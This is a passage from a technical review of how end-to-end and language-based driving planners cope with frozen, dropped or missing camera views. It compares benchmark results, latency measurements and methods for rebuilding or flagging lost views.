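Comparing the pictures with the car's motion works better for some cameras than for others. When the car is driving at 10 metres per second, a parked car 10 m away in the middle of the back-left picture should shift by about 460 pixels in half a second, more than a quarter of the picture's width. In the same time, a parked car 50 m straight ahead would look only 11% wider. If the front camera freezes while the car is following another vehicle at a steady distance, that vehicle still looks correct, and the freeze is visible only in the road and the surroundings.

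Neighbouring cameras help reveal a frozen view when something crosses from one view to another. An overtaking car might leave the rear picture and never appear in the back-left one, or appear in the front-left picture while an old image of it remains in the back-left one. On an empty road there may be nothing to compare. If the software that collects the pictures stalls, all six views freeze together and remain consistent with one another, so the freeze has to be detected from the timestamps or the car's motion.

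Most of these clues are ambiguous in a single frame, so a detector should combine them over time. *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (2026) notes that sensor-fault monitoring is usually deterministic or binary. A yes-or-no alarm must either react to weak evidence or wait, and at 10 metres per second each second of waiting adds 10 metres to the error for stationary objects. A graded estimate would let the car slow down a little while the evidence builds.

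### Dropped frames

The effect of a dropped frame depends on what the software does next. It can send the model a black frame, repeat the last good one, or skip the decision and keep the last command. Repeating a frame produces a short freeze, which is less dangerous if the software does it on purpose and records the frame's age.

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small physical vehicle that kept its last safe command when the camera timed out. This happened in eight frames across three sessions, none of which ended in a collision or needed a person to intervene. Eight isolated frames are a mild test, and a longer outage would leave the vehicle following an old command without a current camera image.

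The length of an outage also depends on the frame rate. With nuScenes keyframes, the average Frame Lost outage lasts up to 3 seconds. In a simulator that supplies ten pictures a second, the same rule gives average outages of 0.15 to 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 1.5 to 6 metres. A planner could therefore cope with "hard" frame loss in the simulator and still fail at the same setting on keyframes. Even in the simulator, though, about one outage in five at the hard level would last a second or more.

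### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Bench2Drive is a widely used closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) sets out its two main measures. The driving score is an average over the routes, where

score for one route = percentage of the route completed × penalty factors.

The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction.

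These rules are a poor fit for a car with a failed camera, because a car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle scores 60, while one that detects the fault halfway and stops safely scores 50. One version of the scoring also multiplies the score by 0.7 for each instance of driving too slowly, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the first version and 73.86 under the second, so a planner that slows down when its view is incomplete could look much worse under the first.

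The standard test also pauses the simulator while the planner computes, so the images do not become outdated in the meantime. UniDrive-WM, a planner that takes 2.5 seconds per decision, scores 79.31 in this test. On a real road at 10 metres per second, the car would travel 25 metres during each decision.

### Late commands and old pictures in SWIFT

In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the simulator keeps running while the planner computes. Their planner, also called SWIFT, has two parts. A large video network summarises several seconds of video from six cameras and updates its summary once a second. A smaller network combines the summary with the current pictures and makes ten decisions a second. The video network's text prompt is always empty, so SWIFT is not a language-based driver.

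In the delay test, the planner received pictures from one moment, and its command took effect 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds later. Until then, the simulated car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering. The planner began its next decision only when the late command took effect, so a longer delay also meant fewer decisions. By the time the next command replaced it, each command was based on pictures that were 200, 1,000 or 2,000 milliseconds old, twice the delay.

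A separate experiment removed the current pictures without delaying the commands. The planner still received the car's current speed and route, but its visual information was 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old at each decision. The last row of the table gives the result, calculated from the published drops of 10.8 points in driving score and 16.8 points in success rate. The other rows combine three runs of the 220 routes.

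| Condition | Age of the newest pictures behind the current command | Decisions per second | Driving score | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 0–0.1 s | 10 | 80.30 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms delay | 0.1–0.2 s | 10 | 75.62 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms delay | 0.5–1.0 s | 2 | 50.24 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms delay | 1.0–2.0 s | 1 | 11.32 | 0.9% |
| No delay, current pictures removed | 1.0–2.0 s | 10 | about 69.5 | about 39.6% |

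The last two rows have pictures of the same age, yet their driving scores differ by 58 points, so most of the drop at 1,000 milliseconds must come from something other than old pictures. Holding the steering fixed is a likely cause. Even if the planner's pictures were perfect, a car that rounded a bend with a radius of 30 m at 10 m/s and straightened up one second late would turn 19° too far and end up 1.7 m off its line.

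Only the 100-millisecond row changes the delay without changing the number of decisions, so its 4.7-point loss is a fair estimate of how much a short lag lowers this planner's score. The loss can't be attributed to stale camera images alone, because the speed reading and the route information behind each command are also late.

The last row is closer to a camera fault, but it probably understates the danger for other planners. SWIFT's video network was trained to anticipate the next two seconds, which is what a planner with old pictures needs. The summary also kept updating once a second, so the pictures lagged but never froze, whereas five seconds into a real freeze they would have been five seconds old.

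Even with this preparation, old pictures did the most harm in situations that change suddenly. SWIFT's success on emergency braking fell from 88.33% to 61.67%, and on giving way from 60% to 40%. An open-loop test on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company, found a similar pattern. With a summary up to 0.7 seconds old, adding the current pictures raised human raters' scores by 0.415 when another vehicle cut in, but made practically no difference at construction sites (−0.002). These results come from only 20 and 15 decisions respectively for each summary age, but they fit the arithmetic above, since a planner that knows its own speed can work out where a barrier is now but not where another driver has steered.

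On NAVSIM, where the recordings don't change in response to the plan, removing the current pictures lowered SWIFT's score by 1.7 points when the summary was 1.0 second old and by 3.1 points when it was 1.5 seconds old. The loss of 10.8 points on Bench2Drive is several times larger. The two benchmarks use different scoring formulas and scenes, so the ratio means little, but one would expect a larger loss when errors carry over into the next decision.

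SWIFT's experiments use equally old frames from all the cameras, so the views stay consistent with each other. When only one camera freezes, its view is out of date while the other five are current. This may do less harm, because most of the road is still visible. But if the back-left camera froze just before the cyclist arrived, it would keep showing an empty lane, and nothing in the live views would contradict it.

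Researchers could adapt a simple method from the mini-vehicle project to this case. Its simulator stores recent frames in a buffer and gives the driving network a frame from up to 300 milliseconds earlier, while commands still take effect immediately. With a delay of 27 milliseconds, which is typical of the real camera link, the vehicle's average distance from the route rose by about 10%, from 2.2 to 2.4 cm. However, according to the paper, a constant delay is different from one that comes in bursts.

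Applying such a buffer to one of six cameras, and stopping the buffer from advancing, would produce a true freeze. Researchers could run the same routes with that camera frozen, with it black, and with it frozen but the picture's age given in the prompt. If a language-based driver did much better with the age in the prompt, its main problem would be detecting the freeze. If it did no better, it would be unable to allow for the picture's age even when given it.

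### Delays on real cars and language-based drivers

A delay of a second or more is realistic for a large planner. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed DriveVA, a planner built on a video network, on a real car. It typically took 0.12 seconds to prepare the newest picture, 1.03 seconds to compute the plan and 0.34 seconds to process and publish it, for a total of about 1.5 seconds. Counting only the computation would have missed almost a third of the delay. However, DriveVA passes a whole path to a separate controller, which can keep steering along it while it waits for the next plan. SWIFT's simulated car had to hold one steering angle, so its score at 1,000 milliseconds probably underestimates how well a car like this one would drive with that delay.

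The most direct results for language-based systems also come from a real car. In *DrivingBench* (2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let general-purpose models steer, accelerate and brake a Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones, with a person ready to brake. While a model was processing, the car kept moving until the last command ran out. The median time between a model's previous action and its next motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable.

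When GPT-6 Astra drove, the car typically travelled about 4 m between the last picture the model received and the moment its command took effect. The model completed 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second, covering 134.7 m in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, an average of 0.4 m/s, which is slower than walking. At 10 m/s, the car would have travelled 49 m during a pause of 4.9 seconds.

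Stopping to think avoids driving on an old picture but slows the steering, because the Corolla's power steering turns the wheels only once the car is rolling. A change of steering took about 4.0 seconds from rest and 1.9 seconds on the move. Claude Fable mostly drove this way, and its best attempt reached 45% of the course, so its result reflects the car's handling as well as the model's speed and judgement. All the models drove with working cameras, so *DrivingBench* measures how they handle ordinary delay. A model that allows for its own thinking time may still fail to detect a frozen camera.

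Closed-loop simulation tests of language-based drivers can involve image noise rather than frozen or dropped frames. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) ran five models, including the language-based SimLingo, on ten Bench2Drive routes with heavy image noise. Adapting during the drive raised the driving score of all five. But a noisy image still shows where things are now, so adapting to noise may not help a model whose image is clear but several seconds old.

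## Ways to rebuild or work around a missing view

When a camera fails, a car's software can fill the gap with information from neighbouring cameras, earlier images or other sensors. It can also leave the gap unfilled and have the planner drive more carefully. Most tests with a whole camera missing were run on specialist perception networks, which locate objects or free space around the car without a language model. The gains they report are in detection scores rather than in the quality of answers or driving.

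### What a perception network loses with each camera

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2022), in *Cross-view Transformers for real-time Map-view Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network to draw a top-down map of the vehicles and road around a car. They trained it on all six nuScenes views, then tested it with up to three removed at random. Accuracy fell linearly with the number of missing cameras. The views barely overlap, so losing a camera removes the part of the map it covered and leaves the rest about as good as before.

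SurroundOcc, another network, divides the space around the car into half-metre cells and predicts which are occupied and by what. Its main score, IoU, is the volume occupied in both the prediction and the reference, divided by the volume occupied in either. Lin and colleagues measured an IoU of 31.18% with all six cameras, 27.70% with one missing, 20.00% with three missing and 13.57% with five missing. The drop is again close to linear, at about 3.5 points per missing camera.

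The score varied widely around this average, depending on which camera was missing. It fell to 23.51% without the rear camera and 23.96% without the front camera, but only to 29.83% without the front-left camera. The rear camera has the widest view, which partly explains why losing it lowers the score so much. The front and rear cameras also point along the road, where a lot of space is open and visible, while the side cameras often face a nearby wall or parked car.

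### Rebuilding a view from its neighbours

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *M-BEV*, trained object detectors to cope with missing cameras by rebuilding the lost image features, the numbers an encoder would have produced from the picture. The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, a program picks one or more cameras at random and discards their features for the current and previous moments.
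2. It copies a strip of features from each neighbouring view to the matching edge of the gap. In the best version, each strip is 12% of the picture's width.
3. It fills the remaining 76% with placeholder values that are the same for every scene.
4. A small network turns the strips and placeholders into a full set of features, and learns to match those of the withheld picture.
5. The detector trains on the real and rebuilt features together.

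The table gives the mean average precision of two detectors, PETRv2 and BEVStereo. This score is higher when a detector finds more objects and places them correctly, with fewer false detections.

| Missing camera | PETRv2 | PETRv2 with M-BEV | BEVStereo | BEVStereo with M-BEV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.8% | 40.4% | 34.4% | – |
| Front | 30.2% | 32.6% | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| Front-left | 33.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% | 29.7% |
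| Front-right | 32.9% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Back | 21.8% | 32.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Back-left | 35.1% | 36.9% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Back-right | 35.4% | 37.3% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The 10-point gain for PETRv2 without its rear camera is far larger than the others. Much of it seems to come from stopping the missing view from disturbing the rest of the scene, as M-BEV probably did not recover enough of the road behind the car to explain a gain that large. Losing the rear view also made PETRv2 worse at placing the objects it still found. Its average position error rose from 0.75 to 1.02 metres, and M-BEV brought it back to 0.73. BEVStereo's position error hardly changed when it lost the same camera, and M-BEV improved its score by only 2 points.

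Chen and colleagues also separated the effect of training from that of reconstruction. With one random camera missing, PETRv2 scored 31.2%. Training it with missing cameras but without reconstruction raised the score to 33.7%, and adding reconstruction raised it to 35.0%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the training. Reconstruction without this further training reached only 31.3%. The comparison lacks a control with the same amount of extra training on complete views, and the 0.6-point gain with all six cameras suggests that extra training alone may account for a little of the improvement.

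Lin and colleagues' M²-Occ similarly rebuilds features from neighbouring strips. It also stores a typical set of features for each class, such as "car", and moves uncertain cells towards the class they most resemble. With SurroundOcc, it raised IoU from 23.51% to 27.87% without the rear camera, from 23.96% to 29.30% without the front camera, and from 29.83% to 30.49% without the front-left camera.

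With five cameras missing, M²-Occ raised the IoU from 13.57% to 20.24%, about two thirds of the normal score. But the average IoU for the individual classes reached only 5.53%, compared with 17.23% when every camera works. The remaining camera can't show the other sides of the car, so the network must be filling in a typical street layout, which matches a fair amount of the occupied space but gets most of the labels wrong.

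M²-Occ also improved a second network, TPVFormer. The class average rose by about 3.0 points with one camera missing, but it also rose by 2.4 points with all six working, so only about 0.6 points of the first gain can be due to handling the missing view.

Rebuilding views also adds processing time. With one camera missing, M²-Occ took 0.77 seconds instead of 0.50, and with five missing it took 1.25 seconds, because it rebuilds the views one after another. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 2.7 metres in the extra 0.27 seconds.

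*SafeMap* (2025) uses random masking and reconstruction to build detailed road maps. Another module learns to correct the top-down map using the features that all the cameras would have produced. Lane lines and kerbs suit this kind of repair because they usually continue through a gap.

### Why the cyclist stays hidden

When the back-left camera fails, the neighbouring pictures can be the same whether or not a cyclist is in the wedge that only this camera covers. The copied strips and rebuilt features are then the same too, so the detector can't use them to tell whether the cyclist is there, even with more training data or a larger network.

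What the network rebuilds is closer to an average. M²-Occ learns to minimise the squared difference from the true features, and the best prediction under that rule is the mean of all the scenes that fit the neighbouring views. If a cyclist is in the gap in one of 100 such scenes,

rebuilt features = 0.99 × average features without a cyclist + 0.01 × average features with one.

A detector will almost certainly classify this mixture as an empty lane. An empty region in the output then means only that such places are usually empty, which is much weaker evidence than a camera view of the region.

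Chen and colleagues write that "there is no clue" for the middle of the lost view, and that small and distant objects there remain hard to detect. The vehicles that reappear are near the edges, where a neighbouring camera captures part of them.

The class scores fit this account. With the rear camera missing, M²-Occ raised SurroundOcc's score for drivable road from 28.11% to 34.24%, but lowered its score for pedestrians from 8.68% to 5.96% and for traffic cones from 7.40% to 5.47%. Lin and colleagues write approvingly that M²-Occ "successfully hallucinates the drivable surface and vehicle structures" when the front view is missing. Filling in road surface is often reasonable, but any vehicle the model adds that no working camera captures is invented, even if its shape looks right.

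### Filling the gap with an earlier picture

An earlier picture from the same camera can show the hidden object itself if it was already in view. Guo and Song, whose HIDE test covers a hazard with simulated dirt or glare, used this idea in a repair called temporal reference fill (TRF). It runs in front of an unchanged planner and needs no training.

TRF stores the last clean frame from each camera as a reference, *R*. When a new frame *F* arrives, it divides both into blocks about one fortieth of the picture's width and flags a block for either of two reasons:

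- More than half of its pixels are close to pure white, but fewer than a fifth were in the reference.
- The average strength of its edges has fallen below 35% of the reference value. This rule skips the 30% of blocks that were flattest in the reference, such as sky and smooth road.

After removing small specks, TRF computes the flagged share of the picture, *a*, and chooses what to send to the planner:

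- If *a* = 0, it sends *F* unchanged.
- If *a* is at most 0.25, it sends *F* × (1 − *M*) + *R* × *M*, where *M* is 1 in the damaged area and 0 elsewhere, with a soft edge.
- If *a* is above 0.25, it sends the whole of *R*.

The basic version of TRF first warps the reference to match the car's new position. This did harm because the warp treats the scene as flat and stretches nearby objects. When Guo and Song removed it, the collision rate under dirt fell from 18.2% to 17.5%, and sending the whole old frame lowered it to 15.5%. A variant, TRF-G, therefore omits the warp. It also tries to remove haze from the current frame when more than half of the picture is flagged but hardly any of it is white, because fog usually covers the older frames too.

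Guo and Song compared the repairs on about 600 scenes they had not used in the design. "Reuse" means sending the old frame whenever the detector flags anything.

| Repair | AutoVLA, clean | AutoVLA, dirt over the hazard | Qwen-Drive, clean | Qwen-Drive, dirt over the hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.8% | 25.6% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Filling from the current picture | 21.0% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
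| ProPainter, a video-repair network | 20.8% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Reuse | 21.2% | 23.3% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Adaptive TRF | 20.5% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| TRF-G | 20.7% | 21.5% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

Dirt added 5.8 points to AutoVLA's collision rate, and TRF-G removed 4.1 of them. For Qwen-Drive, dirt added 8.2 points and TRF-G removed 6.1. Plain reuse did about as well for Qwen-Drive, which makes sense because the detector flagged about a third of an average dirty frame. That is above the quarter-picture limit, so in a typical scene TRF also sends the whole old frame.

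The two methods differ more on clean pictures. The detector flags something in most of them because the scene has changed since the reference. Plain reuse then replaces a good picture with an old one. Qwen-Drive's collision rate on clean pictures was 6.2% with reuse and 4.3% with TRF-G.

Filling the damaged area from the rest of the current picture also lowered Qwen-Drive's collision rate, from 13.4% to 10.0%. Filling can't restore a hazard that is fully covered, so part of the harm may come from the strange dark patch itself. Filling did not help AutoVLA.

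### When the old picture misleads

The reference frame in these tests was two seconds old. That does little harm at HIDE's low speeds, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second would have moved 30 metres since the frame was taken. If a pedestrian had stepped into the road in that time, TRF would cover the damaged area with a convincing picture of an empty road.

If all four frames that AutoVLA or Qwen-Drive receives from a camera are badly damaged, TRF replaces each with the same reference picture, so everything in that view appears to stand still relative to the car.

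The repair can also undo a planner's cautious response to a blocked view. On the daytime scenes used for development, Qwen-Drive planned shorter paths when dirt covered the hazard in the camera view. Adaptive TRF made the paths 1.0 metre longer again, and the collision rate rose from 3.3% to 4.2%. That rise could be chance, but the longer paths are riskier if the old picture is wrong.

Guo and Song didn't test a camera that goes completely black, but their published rules imply that the two versions of TRF would respond differently. A black frame has no edges, so the detector would flag at least the roughly 70% of blocks that had enough texture in the reference. Adaptive TRF would then send the last clean picture. TRF-G would detect a large damaged area with no white in it, classify it as fog and try to remove haze from a black image. Without a simple check for darkness, TRF-G, the version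 with the best average score, would therefore fail under Camera Crash.

Neither version would detect a frozen camera. A repeated frame matches the reference exactly, so TRF would not flag it and would store it as the new reference.

TRF could also make the opposite error and replace live images from a working camera. It updates its reference only after a frame in which it flags nothing, but with a two-second-old reference it flagged more than 2% of the picture in 60% of clean frames. On a fast-moving car, the reference could go without an update for some time, and the current view would differ from it more as it aged. Once the difference exceeded a quarter of the picture, TRF would replace the live images.

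Pictures from earlier drives can also help fill in a missing view. *PriorEye* (2026) retrieves stored street images for the car's location and gives them to the planner alongside the live views. In one example with heavy mud on the cameras, the planner stayed in its lane, while a version without stored images failed to plan a safe path. Stored images can show the road's layout but not the people and vehicles currently on it. In another example, the system retrieved images from about 500 metres away, and the planned path barely changed. The planner may have recognised the mismatch, which would be reassuring, or the stored images may have had little influence in that scene.

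### Lidar, radar and adaptation during use

A different sensor can detect the cyclist directly. RoboDriveVLM, the planner that Liao and colleagues built alongside their RoboDriveBench test, adds lidar and radar to the cameras. A program removes the ground points from the lidar data and draws the rest as a top-down picture whose colour channels encode height. It draws the radar points the same way, with lines showing the speed of moving objects. The VLM receives these pictures with the camera images and a text prompt for each sensor, and writes a path.

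Liao and colleagues then adapt the model to damaged input without correct answers:

1. The model plans three paths for the same moment: one from the cameras, one from lidar and one from all the sensors.
2. A program multiplies the probabilities of each path's tokens and picks the path with the highest result.
3. The model trains on that path as if it were correct.

They repeat this for 32 samples before the test begins.

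RoboDriveBench has no missing-camera condition. The closest condition is darkness, because it degrades the camera images but leaves the lidar data intact. Each cell below gives the displacement error and the collision rate. The darkness figures are averages over three levels.

| Version of RoboDriveVLM | Clean | Darkness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras only | 0.43 m, 0.18% | 0.65 m, 0.31% |
| With lidar and radar | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.57 m, 0.25% |
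| With lidar, radar and adaptation | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.50 m, 0.19% |

Lidar and radar improved the planner in both conditions but gave it little protection against the loss of camera detail. Darkness raised the error by 51% without them and by 46% with them. Nearly all of the increase came from the darkest level, where the version with lidar and radar had an error of 0.91 metres and a collision rate of 0.46%, more than three times its normal rate. Its lidar still worked perfectly, so a model with a second sensor evidently doesn't automatically switch to it when the cameras stop being useful.

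Adaptation reduced the increase in error to 28%, but it used 32 samples of the same kind of damage before the test. A car whose camera has just failed would have no such samples. Choosing the most probable path is also risky when a view is black. Some models always answered "going ahead", whatever the picture showed, and a planner that gives "keep straight" a high probability could train itself to keep straight.

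Other fusion methods estimate each sensor's reliability. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) uses such estimates to weight cameras and lidar in different parts of the scene. In one simulated night drive, a standard planner treated a gravel shoulder as road and left the carriageway at a bend, while the weighted version finished the route. But the paper lists total signal loss as a weakness, because the network's reliability estimate is no longer informative under those conditions. A separate check for black images could cover this case.

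### A VLM that chooses the repair

In the conference version of DriveBench, Xie and colleagues used a VLM, InternVL2, to identify the type of damage in an image instead of answering questions about the road. They trained a separate restoration network for each type of damage. InternVL2 picks the network to apply, and an object detector then processes the restored image. Developers can add a new restoration network without retraining the detector.

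The team tested this on brightness, darkness, fog, snow, reduced colour depth and motion blur. The nuScenes detection score, which combines detection with the accuracy of position, size, speed and similar properties, rose as follows:

| Detector | Clean | Damaged | Damaged, then restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR3D | 43.41 | 30.76 | 34.12 |
| BEVFormer | 51.71 | 30.64 | 35.44 |

The method recovered about a quarter of the loss. The six faults did not include Camera Crash or Frame Lost, so these gains don't carry over to a missing view. A restoration network can sharpen a car in fog because the pixels still contain some information about the car, which a black image lacks.

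Choosing the right tool would also be harder, since InternVL2 was poor at recognising sensor faults in DriveBench's tests. To save computation, Xie and colleagues propose running the VLM only when the environment changes. This is sensible for weather, but a camera can fail between one frame and the next. A fast program would therefore have to detect the fault, and the VLM could then decide whether to use an older picture, rely on another sensor or slow down.

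### Training with cameras missing

M-BEV's results suggest that training a network to cope with missing views helps more than rebuilding them. Similar training exists for VLAs that control robot arms. *REKI* (2026) removes each camera with 15% probability in the first phase of training and 20% in the second, always keeping at least one. It also usually exempts the overhead camera. If each camera on a six-camera car were removed with 20% probability, only 26% of training samples would include all six views.

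*Semantically Disentangled Attention for Multi-Camera Road Segmentation under Missing Camera Conditions* (2026) argues that samples with a missing camera keep a network from learning how the views relate to each other. Its method therefore trains the network first on complete pairs of images, then on a mixture of complete and incomplete pairs. For the incomplete pairs, it switches off the parts of the training objective that need both cameras.

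*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest to the failures described here. Its method, MINT, removes a group of cameras from a random moment onwards or in short bursts, much like Camera Crash and Frame Lost. Each group has an availability value *m*, which is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The model's attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the others, then follows

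attention weight ∝ *m* × exp(relevance of the token).

When *m* = 0, the weight is exactly zero, so the model behaves as if the camera's tokens were not there. Changing the camera's pixels then doesn't alter the model's actions. This would also keep a frozen picture from affecting those actions, if another program detected the freeze and set *m* to 0.

Comparable results for driving VLAs are hard to find, and the method has a pitfall in driving. A VLA usually learns by imitating recorded drivers, who could see in every direction. If a program hides the back-left view in a recording where the driver changed lanes, the training target is still the lane change, so the model learns to change lanes without that view. It may drive less erratically when a camera fails, but it won't drive more cautiously unless developers also change the target, for example to staying in the lane until the view returns.

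### Whether the planner knows about the gap

*Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) describes the missing area to a language model instead of filling it in. In the CARLA simulator, the model receives left, front and right images in which a black area with a red outline marks what the car can't see. The prompt names a hazard that the area may conceal and how that hazard may be moving. The model must decide how many steps it can safely plan ahead, given the distance to the missing area, and state what each view must show before the car takes the next step. "Stop" is one of the actions it can choose.

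The possible hazard also comes from general knowledge, like the details that other models invent, but the prompt presents it as a possibility to guard against. Most of the repairs give the planner or detector no such warning:

| Method | Tested without a whole camera | What the planner or detector receives | Information about the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-BEV, M²-Occ | Yes | Rebuilt features in the usual format | None described |
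| TRF | No, part of the front view | An ordinary-looking picture with old content | None |
| RoboDriveVLM | No, darkness at most | Pictures from all sensors | None described |
| DriveBench's repair agent | No | A restored picture | None described |
| MINT | Yes, on robot arms | Nothing from the missing camera | Availability value |
| *Driving Through Uncertainty* | No, parts of the views | A marked black area | Outline and text |

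A warning that a view is missing or old would take little work to add. M-BEV and M²-Occ already need the missing camera to be identified before they can rebuild its features, and TRF computes exactly which part of the picture is old. A language-based planner could receive the warning as a line of text, such as "front view: two seconds old". An occupancy network could mark cells that no working camera covers as unknown instead of empty.

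The right response depends on which camera has failed. If the front view is gone, slowing down makes sense. Suppose the last good picture showed 30 metres of clear road, and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. It must start braking within two seconds of that picture to stop within the road it has seen, and even that assumes nobody enters the road in the meantime.

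Without the back-left view, slowing down does little to protect the cyclist, and braking hard could surprise someone behind. It is safer to stay in the lane until the camera recovers or another sensor confirms that the left lane is clear.
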